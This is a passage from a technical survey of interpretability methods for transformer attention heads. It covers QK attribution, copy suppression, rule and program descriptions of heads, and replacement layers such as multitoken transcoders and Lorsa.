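The circles also affect behaviour. Mistral 7B correctly answers 31 of 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circles too but answers only 8 of the questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

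The seven days of the week could also be seven separate features that happen to lie on a circle. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Olah suggests that continuity would be evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature, for example if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday and "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday. But they found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and do not know whether these are rare or their method misses them. Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature also describes only how activations are distributed, not how the model uses them.

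### What the test would mean for a QK circuit

Engels and colleagues do not apply their definition to attention heads, so what follows is an extrapolation from their work. An attention score involves two spaces, one for queries and one for keys, and a split has to work in both. As before, changing the basis of the queries and keys with an invertible matrix Λ leaves every score the same. If we then divide the new coordinates into groups a and b, the score is

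$$q\cdot k = q_a\cdot k_a + q_b\cdot k_b$$

Engels and colleagues allow only rotations, but a test for heads should allow any Λ. It would use the token pairs where the head's attention is strong.

The mixture condition carries over well. A head is a mixture if, for some Λ, each of these pairs uses only one of the two terms. The toy head meets it because years use one term and split words use the other. The clusters in the line width head suggest a mixture but don't prove it, because separate clusters can still use the same dimensions. In the answer selection head, the features for different tasks lie close together in the queries and keys, where the test applies, although the head looks like a mixture in the residual stream because different tasks activate different features there.

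The separability condition can give the wrong answer. The head in the earlier example reads whether a token is French or English and whether it is a noun or a verb. If all four kinds of token are equally common, the two properties are independent, so the head counts as reducible. But replacing it with two rank-1 heads cut the attention on the French noun from 81% to 45%, because the head has to use the two properties together even though they are independent in the text.

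In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a different definition that suits attention better, based on whether one can split a representation without changing the model's answers on a chosen set of prompts. They preferred the statistical definition because it can be used to find features without choosing prompts in advance. For a head, the equivalent test is to replace it with two heads, one for each group of coordinates, and compare the outputs. With a resting token, the toy head passes this test, while the head for language and word class fails. Luger and colleagues propose the same kind of test for the line width head. Applying it to the answer selection head would require a candidate split, and so far neither PCA nor the attributions have yielded one.

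## Displaying and describing what a high-rank head does

Researchers can list a transcoder neuron's top examples because it has a single activation per token to sort by. A head has no single equivalent, since in a 1,000-token text it computes 500,500 attention weights, one for each token paired with itself or an earlier token, and writes a vector at every position. Researchers must first choose what to sort by, and different choices give different lists. For example, if a head attends to the first token by default, its largest weights may occur where it copies almost nothing.

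In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues sort texts by the largest attention weight in each, ignoring the first token, and sample examples from every tenth of the range. For their projections, they use the token pairs with the largest outputs instead. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data.

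### Attention patterns, top tokens and projections

The central display shows a text, with lines from a chosen token to the tokens the head attends to. This works well for induction heads, which attend from a token to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Lin and Chanin show a head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B on a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". When the name recurs, the lines lead from each of its tokens to the token that came next the previous time. Researchers can find such heads by their induction score, their average attention to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

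An attention pattern shows where the head attends, but not why or what it copies. A large attention weight also doesn't necessarily have a large effect. As *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation, because they found little correlation between attention weights and the importance of the inputs. Others replied that the weights can be meaningful under certain conditions.

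One can also retrain the model to make its attention patterns easier to read. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two models with a penalty on the number of active attention connections. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, while the models' average prediction loss rose by about 0.02 and 0.04. So few connections remain that a person can follow them all. But they are the connections of the retrained model, not the original, and the scoring rule behind each one can still have a rank as high as d_head.

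HeadVis also lists the tokens with the highest average attention, separately for queries and keys. For one middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, both lists consist mostly of places, with some people and teams. The lists don't show how queries and keys pair up, which the QK circuit determines. A head that attends from each country to its own cities could produce these lists, as could one that attends from each country to every city except its own.

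Projections do show queries and keys as vectors. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, plot both in one shared space, where the arrangement of the points often reflects the attention pattern. Distance in such a plot is an imperfect guide to the score, because

$$q\cdot k = \tfrac12\left(\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - \lVert q-k\rVert^2\right)$$

so the nearest key has the highest score only if the keys have similar lengths. The positions of the points also depend on the basis chosen for the queries and keys, as do the results of PCA on either. PCA on the head's outputs doesn't have this problem, but like any plot it shows only two or three of up to 128 dimensions.

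Singular vectors don't depend on the choice of basis. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang et al., 2026) treats the singular vectors of a head's QK and OV matrices as features and labels them with a standard automatic method. Each head gets several labels instead of one. But a singular vector can blend several features, so its label may not fit any one of them.

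### How QK attribution works

QK attribution, the method of Kamath and colleagues, explains one attention score in terms of features. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, which gives the vectors at the query position i and the key position j as sums:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n a'_n f_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

The f's are feature directions, a and a′ are the features' activations at the two positions, b is a constant bias, and the ε's are whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With W for W_Q transposed times W_K, multiplying out the score gives

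$$x_i^{\mathsf T} W x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m a'_n\,(f_m^{\mathsf T} W f_n) \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

These terms add up exactly to the score before division by the square root of d_head. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the feature labels in the largest ones. If the model normalises its vectors first, the method uses a linear approximation of that step.

The number f_mᵀWf_n plays the same role as d·e′ between two transcoder neurons, because it is fixed after training. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes its two halves. Multiplying a feature by W_Q shows how it changes what a position attends to, and multiplying it by W_K shows how it changes the attention that position receives from later ones.

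One example is the prompt where the model continues "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The numbers in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern Kamath and colleagues found. Each entry is the product of the query-side activation, the key-side activation and the fixed number for that pair.

| | Key side: token after "Mary" (activation 4) | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
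| Query side: "Mary" (activation 3) | 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6 | 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Query side: name of an aunt or uncle (activation 2) | 2 × 4 × (−0.1) = −0.8 | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 |

The four terms add up to 8.5, almost all of it from the two matching pairs. The diagonal entries multiply to 18 and the off-diagonal entries to −0.24. Because these products differ, the table has rank 2. The activations only rescale the table's rows and columns, which leaves its rank unchanged, and that rank cannot exceed the rank of W. One prompt can therefore give a lower bound on the rank of a head's QK matrix. In practice, small cross terms give nearly every table full rank, so the number of strong pairs that don't interact with each other is more informative than the rank.

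Kamath and colleagues also tested whether the terms they found affect behaviour. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, QK attributions pointed to key-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle. They removed these features at "Sally" from only the QK circuits of the most important heads, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, probably because other heads otherwise compensate for the change. The test supports the attributions, but it concerns a group of heads and doesn't fully explain any one of them.

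### What QK attribution leaves out

The number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features. If 50 features are active at each position, adding the bias and the error gives 52 components on each side, so a single score has 2,704 terms. One can also calculate the fixed numbers for all pairs of features without running the model on any text, but the dictionary in HeadVis has 10 million features, so there are 10¹⁴ pairs. Many of these pairs are presumably never active together, and such pairs also caused the interference problem for transcoders.

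Some terms contain no pair of features. The general preference for names in the "Aunt Mary" heads, for example, comes from the query-side bias combined with key-side name features. A query-side feature combined with the key-side bias has almost no effect, because the softmax cancels it. The error terms have no labels. In the multiple-choice example, they prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model computes its "correct answer" features.

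QK attribution also requires a trained dictionary of features, and its results are limited by the quality of that dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a way to find matching query and key features without one. A list of features still describes only the examples a researcher has examined, which is how the line width head's cut-off at 1986 went unnoticed.

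The most serious gap is competition inside the softmax. Suppose a token has a score of 5 and ten others have a score of 0. The first token gets 94% of the attention. If we add one more token with a score of 7, the first token's share falls to 12%, although its score and every term in that score are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for the competing tokens as well, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. They don't know how common such rules are, because they have only studied one pair of tokens at a time.

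### A head that matches rhymes

Within these limits, feature attributions can show a simple rule behind a confusing pattern. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head matches sounds, since its largest QK term pairs a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Ordinary induction, which matches tokens, can't explain the pattern because "gleam" has not appeared before.

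The OV circuit does the same thing as in ordinary induction. It reads "the current token is a line break" and writes "say a line break". All of the fuzziness is in the QK circuit. The researchers found similar heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another. These heads are more common in the middle layers. The induction score is a poor way to find them because it counts only exact repetitions.

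### A head that attends to what doesn't belong

The middle-layer head whose top tokens are mostly places was much harder to understand. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head attends less between tokens that belong together. To test this, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in a certain country, when one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

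The vectors show the same pattern. With the averages subtracted, the mean cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. The basis used for queries and keys affects the size of the −0.47 but not its sign.

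Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression. It explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text. Some examples have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region. One puzzling example turned out to fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution found a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had written there by attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity.

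Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Across the other 51 African countries, the median was only 0.27. Same-set suppression correctly predicts that Zambia gets less attention than the others, but it doesn't explain why Ivory Coast gets so much more than a typical country.

### Heads that check whether two things agree

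Kamath and colleagues found a simpler summary for two types of head that help Claude 3.5 Haiku answer yes-or-no questions. Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and if the prompt has "red" instead, it answers "No". What they call concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when the two don't match. In the QK attributions, the pair of yellow and banana features raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and the pair of red and banana features does the reverse.

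The researchers then replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads alone, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the "5" in the sum. The researchers did not find clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the prompt.

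These heads differ in the eigenvalues of W, which are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. If v is a unit vector with Wv = λv, then

$$v^{\mathsf T} W v = \lambda$$

so a query and a key that both point along v score λ with each other. Positive eigenvalues therefore suggest that like attends to like, and negative ones that it avoids like. The eigenvalues depend only on W, so researchers can calculate them without features, text or a choice of basis.

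However, they don't describe the whole form. Both of these matrices have 1 as their only eigenvalue:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matches each of two features with itself. The second does too, but it also gives a score of 5 when the first feature is on the query side and the second is on the key side, which outweighs both matches. We also can't tell from the signs of the eigenvalues which features the head compares, so we can't use them to predict its attention on a new text.

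### Lists of rules and programs

A good way to test a description of a head is to use it to predict what the head does on new text, because a vague description can seem to fit any example. Researchers have tried several kinds of description that can be tested this way. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, covers a method that scores how strongly a head implements relations chosen in advance, such as country to capital or word to antonym. These scores make heads easy to compare, but the method can't discover relations outside the chosen list.

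Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules from the weights of GPT-2 small. They train a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and try to predict when each of its features is active. They use three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one thing follows another at any distance. One feature is active on "then" if "If" came earlier.
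- **Absence rules** suppress a feature when a distracting token is present.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something has appeared. One feature is more active when "games" has appeared several times.

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. Friedman and colleagues narrow these to 10,000 candidates per output feature and rank them either by their weights or by their influence on a small set of examples. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the rules did worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules had to separate a feature's strongest examples from random text on which it was inactive. Such a test includes few cases where a rule applies but the feature is inactive, so it can fail to detect rules that are too broad.

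Absence rules show how softmax competition works in a real head. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" is also present, the feature is much weaker. The attention score from "com" is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://". What the head copies from "twitter" barely affects the feature (−0.007, compared with +0.119 for "://"), so "twitter" weakens it almost entirely by drawing attention away from "://". Studying only the pair "://" and "com" would not reveal this. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer have absence rules. Inserting more copies of the distracting token weakened the features further.

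These rules are readable, but each autoencoder has 2,048 output features, so at 100 rules per feature a single head would need about 200,000 rules.

A program can be much shorter. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of a head's strongest attention weights and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the full attention pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, then searched the whole collection of programs for the best one for each head. They scored programs on new stories by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true patterns by the total area the two patterns cover. The average score was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two.

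A program can score well and still miss most of what matters about a head. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token, where it rests, and 20% on a token from which it copies something. A program that always predicts the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%, but misses the copying. Many of the best programs are simple rules of this kind. When Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches, they could replace up to 30–40% of heads without a significant loss on question answering. But in TinyLlama, using programs worked no better than deleting the heads until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. They conclude that the first heads they replaced were mostly resting. Programs did better than deletion after that point, and at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama, but a substantial fraction of heads still scored below 60%.

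### One sentence for a whole head

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough description of a single head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which has a d_head of 64. When the model is about to predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that earlier token and lowers its probability. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head makes "love" less likely and "war" more likely.

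The first check of this rule used the weights. The direction that promotes a given token served as the query and was compared with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. On the OV side, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them.

They then removed everything else the head does and measured how much of its effect on the model's predictions remained. At each position, they kept only the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that suppresses the attended token. On ordinary text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect, measured by how far the predicted probabilities moved. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%.

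These figures depend on the measure and on how strict the test is. By the average absolute change in prediction loss, the rule explains only 45%. Many other heads also score above 50% on one restriction or the other, though none scores as high as this head on both together. The test also keeps the head's real attention weights on the remaining tokens, so it shows that the head attends to the right tokens but not that the rule predicts how strongly it attends to them. Recalculating attention using only the direction that promotes each token recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and making other adjustments raised this to 61%. The queries must contain something else that matters, which the researchers have not identified.

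A short verbal rule can therefore describe a high-rank head even when no short list of directions can. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the head matches about 48,000 of them with themselves using at most 64 dimensions. Each dimension must help match thousands of tokens, so a label for one dimension would explain little. The rule "attend to what the model is about to repeat" describes all the matches. The farthest-point heads that Amsel and colleagues trained are another example.

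How well such a rule can be tested depends on how precisely its terms are defined. McDougall and colleagues could test copy suppression because they could separately measure what the model is about to predict. They did this by applying the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. Luger and colleagues have no comparable measure of the "relevant" content that the answer selection head attends to.

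## Replacing an attention layer with units that write one direction

Researchers can train a replacement for a whole attention layer, as they do with transcoders for MLP layers, instead of describing heads one at a time. Three kinds of replacement have produced units that researchers can label: sparse autoencoders on the layer's output, multitoken transcoders, and Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). In all three, each unit writes a single direction to the residual stream, as a transcoder neuron does. They differ mainly in where a unit's attention pattern comes from, and none gets it from a low-rank QK circuit.

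| Method | What a unit reads | Its attention pattern | Where sparsity applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the output | One direction in the heads' combined output | The original heads' patterns | After information has moved |
| Multitoken transcoder | One direction at each source token | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns | Before information moves |
| Lorsa | One direction at each source token | A new QK circuit with the original head dimension, shared by many units | After information has moved |

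### Sparse autoencoders on the layer's output

For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers joined the averaged value vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Let u^h be the part of a feature's encoder direction that belongs to head h, and A^h the head's attention weights. The feature's activation at position i is then

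$$z_i = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,(u^h \cdot W^h_V x_j) + b\Big)$$

When the feature is active, it writes z_i times one direction. It reads one direction per head, using the original model's attention weights. The autoencoder therefore simplifies what the layer writes but leaves the QK circuits unchanged.

The terms of the double sum show how much each head and each earlier token contributed to the feature. One feature in a two-layer model is active when the current token came just before "board" earlier in the text, as at the end of "blackboard: shared black". In a million tokens, the researchers found only 68 places where this was true but the feature was inactive. In those places, a different token was often even more likely to come next.

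In GPT-2 small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active on each token, depending on the layer, and the researchers judged 80% of a random sample of features interpretable. Setting a layer's output to zero makes the model's predictions worse. Using the autoencoder's reconstruction instead avoided 76% to 99% of that decline, depending on the layer.

The researchers then examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. This estimate may be too high because a head with a single high-rank behaviour, such as copying whatever is relevant, also writes in many directions. The autoencoder turns these directions into separate features that can look unrelated.

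*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025), a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, describes adding such features to graphs built with cross-layer transcoders. The new graphs showed the layer and token where each attention step happened. This helped less than the team had hoped, because a reader could often guess the attention features from the old graph. The features also show only where information arrives, not what was active at the token it came from or why a head attended to that token.

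### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues preferred a design that covers both ends of the movement. A multitoken transcoder takes in the residual stream for a whole text and predicts the attention layer's output at every position. Feature k does this in three steps:

$$s_{kj} = \operatorname{ReLU}(e_k\cdot x_j + b_k), \qquad z_{ki} = \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h m_{kh}\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\,s_{kj}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_k z_{ki}\,d_k$$

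The feature first computes an activation at every source token, exactly as a transcoder neuron would. It then moves these activations to later tokens using a weighted sum of the original heads' attention patterns. The weights m_kh, which make up the feature's head-loading vector, are the same for every text and can be negative. Finally, the feature writes its direction d_k at each token that received an activation.

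Once the attention patterns are known, the feature has one input direction and one output direction, so it is as simple as a transcoder neuron. But the patterns still come from the original QK circuits.

The toy head attends from "776" to "1" and from "ability" to "interpret", and this design can separate the two behaviours into two features. One feature is active on "1" and writes (1, 0), and the other is active on "interpret" and writes (0, 1). Both have the same head-loading vector because they use the same head. If a behaviour is spread over two heads, a single feature can load on both.

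Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising tokens, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks sentiment that is about to be reversed, and its output changes sign when the reversal comes. A common but unexplained type attends positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it, which a single ordinary head cannot do because its attention weights are never negative.

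Combining "where to attend" and "what to move" in one unit makes sense only if the two are coupled. To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which learns its features without any information about attention, and a second decoder that moves each feature through one head. These features were substantially harder to interpret than those of a multitoken transcoder that also used one head per feature. Their reconstruction was somewhat better when very few features were active, but otherwise similar or much worse. The researchers concluded that the two are probably coupled.

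### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Lorsa replaces the original attention patterns as well. He and colleagues train thousands of small attention heads to predict the layer's output from its input. Each of these units has one value direction w_v and one output direction w_o, and its activation at position i is

$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j)$$

At each position, only the units with the largest activations write, and each writes z_i times w_o. The attention weights A come from a new QK circuit with the same head dimension as the original heads. For Pythia-160M, whose heads have a d_head of 64, He and colleagues used 6,144 units in 96 groups of 64. The units in each group share one QK circuit, and 64 units across the layer are active on each token.

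A group of 64 Lorsa units with shared queries and keys is almost the same as an ordinary head whose OV circuit has been split into 64 rank-1 pieces. Such a split is arbitrary in an ordinary head but not in Lorsa, because the rule that keeps only the largest activations applies to each unit separately, so mixing the units would change which ones are kept. This gives the output side a privileged basis, much as ReLU does for MLP neurons. No similar rule applies to the 64 coordinates of the shared queries and keys, so these are no more meaningful than in an ordinary head.

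Researchers can sort texts by a unit's activation, as with a transcoder neuron, and split that activation into the contribution A_ij(w_v·x_j) of each earlier token. He et al. call these contributions the z pattern. Units found this way include a successor unit, which predicts the next number in a sequence, and one that carries the topic of the presidency forward through a text. He et al. also report units that perform induction on characters instead of tokens.

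For example, on the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B carry the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units do the same for 62.

To compare Lorsa with sparse autoencoders, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of each unit from its top examples and then use that explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on other texts. They ran this test on activations and on z patterns in Pythia-160M. Lorsa's units scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and autoencoder features in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. On this test, Lorsa therefore does about as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers already find useful. The test covers when a unit is active and which tokens it draws on, but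 it doesn't require an explanation of the shared QK circuit.

In both methods, most of the learned units are never active, which wastes most of the computation. The Fudan University team behind Lorsa maintains the method in OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* software. On the software's page, the team attributes these dead units to attention outputs that occupy only a small part of the residual stream, and proposes starting the training inside that part.

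### Why Lorsa's QK circuits stay large

He and colleagues write that a unit would ideally have one-dimensional QK and OV circuits. They tried smaller QK dimensions on Pythia-160M, and the reconstruction became much worse once the dimension fell below the original 64, both with texts of 256 tokens and with texts of 1,024.

The layers compared had the same number of parameters per unit, whatever the rank of their QK circuits. A unit's value and output directions take 2 × d_model parameters. A QK circuit of dimension 64 takes 128 × d_model, but 64 units share it, which adds another 2 × d_model per unit. At dimension 32, a circuit is half the size and only 32 units share it, so the parameters per unit stay the same while the number of QK circuits doubles. At dimension 1, every unit could have its own QK circuit. A layer with more circuits of lower rank still did worse than one with fewer circuits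 of full rank.

The layer's error rises when the QK dimension of its units is cut, which He et al. take as a sign that the units' QK circuits may be multidimensional. But the error is for the whole layer, so it doesn't show how many dimensions any particular unit needs. It would rise even if only induction needed a high rank and everything else needed very little. It may also rise because low-rank units are harder to train.

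He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa needs new QK circuits. Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it kept the original QK weights, and 11.3% when it learned its own from a random start. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original weights lack, but the difference is small, so Lorsa gets most of its accuracy even with the original QK weights. OpenMOSS's guide to the current code, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends starting from the original model's attention weights, and also recommends matching the model's head dimension and using at least as many QK circuits as the layer has heads.

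### Do behaviours spread over several heads?

These replacements also provide most of the evidence on attention superposition in real language models. Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the multitoken transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. The researchers said these results made them moderately more confident that attention superposition occurs.

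Some of this loss would occur even without the troublesome kind of superposition. Suppose two heads both perform induction, and each is easy to understand by itself. One unrestricted feature can span both heads, but the restricted version needs two features with the same input and output directions, which doubles the number of active features.

He et al. traced each Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M back to the original heads and counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of the unit. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and the remaining eighth from more than three. The main text of the paper puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, but the breakdown in the appendix adds up to half. One example, a unit that performs induction for the word "you", draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer, both known induction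 heads. These two heads seem to share a function that can be identified in each of them separately.

The counts from Lorsa and the single-head test therefore don't supply the confirmed example that Luger and colleagues are looking for. To find one, researchers would have to take units that load on several heads and check whether each head's share is readable on its own.

Behaviours may also be spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and one on each layer separately. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. The researchers see this as significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. However, values are linear functions of the residual stream, and much of what is in the stream at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. The joint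 autoencoder can save features by representing this shared information once, even if the heads in the two layers use it for different purposes.

### What a single output direction separates, and what it splits

Luger and colleagues give a good reason for the shared design, which is that the same basis can, at least in principle, handle both polysemanticity and attention superposition. If a polysemantic head writes its behaviours in different directions, units with one output direction each can separate them. If several heads carry out one behaviour together, their outputs add up to one net direction, so a single unit can represent the behaviour.

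The drawback is that any behaviour that writes in many directions gets split up. Luger and colleagues give the examples of copying and succession, the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from 1 to 2. A head that copies must write a different direction for each thing it copies, so the autoencoders in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* contain hundreds of features of the form "this token is next by induction", including the "board" feature. Lorsa has separate units for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. A single sentence describes the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small well, but the head would be split up in the same way because it suppresses tens of thousands of different tokens.

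Grouping related units afterwards may partly recover the behaviours that were split across them. Jermyn and colleagues found that features with similar head-loading vectors often belong together. Induction features form clear clusters, and other clusters track the position in a sentence or predict delimiters. In Lorsa, units that share a QK circuit often have related functions, but He and colleagues also found groups with no clear connection. This is unsurprising because the designers fix the group size in advance, while one behaviour may need 3 output directions and another may need 300.

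Jermyn and colleagues used their clusters to estimate how many output directions real behaviours have. Across a wide range of clustering settings, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with many small clusters, fewer large ones and no gap between them. They had expected two distinct groups, with many small clusters for rules that write one fixed direction and a few large ones for behaviours that copy. An autoencoder trained on the values of two layers gave similar results. They concluded that there is no preferred output dimension, and that behaviours may range continuously from rules that move one direction to induction that moves large parts of the residual stream.

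Cluster size is only a rough measure of a behaviour's rank. In the toy head, the features for years and for split words have the same head-loading vector, so they fall into one cluster of two, even though they are separate behaviours that each write one direction. Real polysemantic heads would produce larger clusters of this kind. Cluster size can also overstate rank because a hundred features can lie in a space of only twenty dimensions. The power law is decent evidence against two sharply separated families of attention behaviour, but it doesn't give the rank of any individual behaviour.

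### Complete Replacement Models

Researchers can replace every layer of a model by using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLP layers. OpenMOSS announced such Complete Replacement Models in *Bridging the Attention Gap* on 12 February 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April that Neuronpedia could use one for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to generate graphs.

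The connections between the two kinds of unit are nearly as simple as those between transcoder neurons. Suppose a transcoder neuron has activation a_j at position j and output direction d. Ignoring normalisation, its contributions to the activation of a later Lorsa unit at position i, and that unit's contribution to a still later neuron with input direction e′, are

$$A_{ij}\,a_j\,(d\cdot w_v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_i\,(w_o\cdot e')$$

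Both dot products are fixed after training, but the attention weight A_ij depends on the text through a QK circuit of rank 64 or 128 and through the scores of all the competing tokens.

To explain that weight, the graphs use a form of QK attribution. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a Lorsa unit shows which features, and which pairs of query-side and key-side features, contribute most to its attention. This improves on graphs that hold the attention weights fixed. On a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, such a list could supply the missing match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". But the list covers only one prompt and has the same limits as any QK attribution. The single output direction makes a Lorsa unit easy to place in a graph, but it doesn't make the unit's attention rule any shorter.

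*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of a fully replaced model. It applies transcoders and Lorsa to all layers of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Three chess players rated how consistent each unit's activations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and the model's own MLP neurons 2.05. The players did not see the z patterns, which kept the comparison blind but probably put Lorsa at a disadvantage.

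Chess also allows exact tests. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of a number of units and compared it with the unit's activations:

| Rule for a Lorsa unit | Activations that fit the rule | Cases under the rule where the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach (layer 7) | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
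| Squares of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |

For the knight and bishop units, the rule also specifies the square the information comes from, so it describes an attention behaviour and not just an activation. The middle column shows that the rules are rarely wrong when a unit is active, but the last column shows that they are often too broad. Lin and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, where several narrower units each cover part of one concept. The king unit, for example, is active in fewer than a tenth of the cases its rule covers, so something else must determine when it activates.

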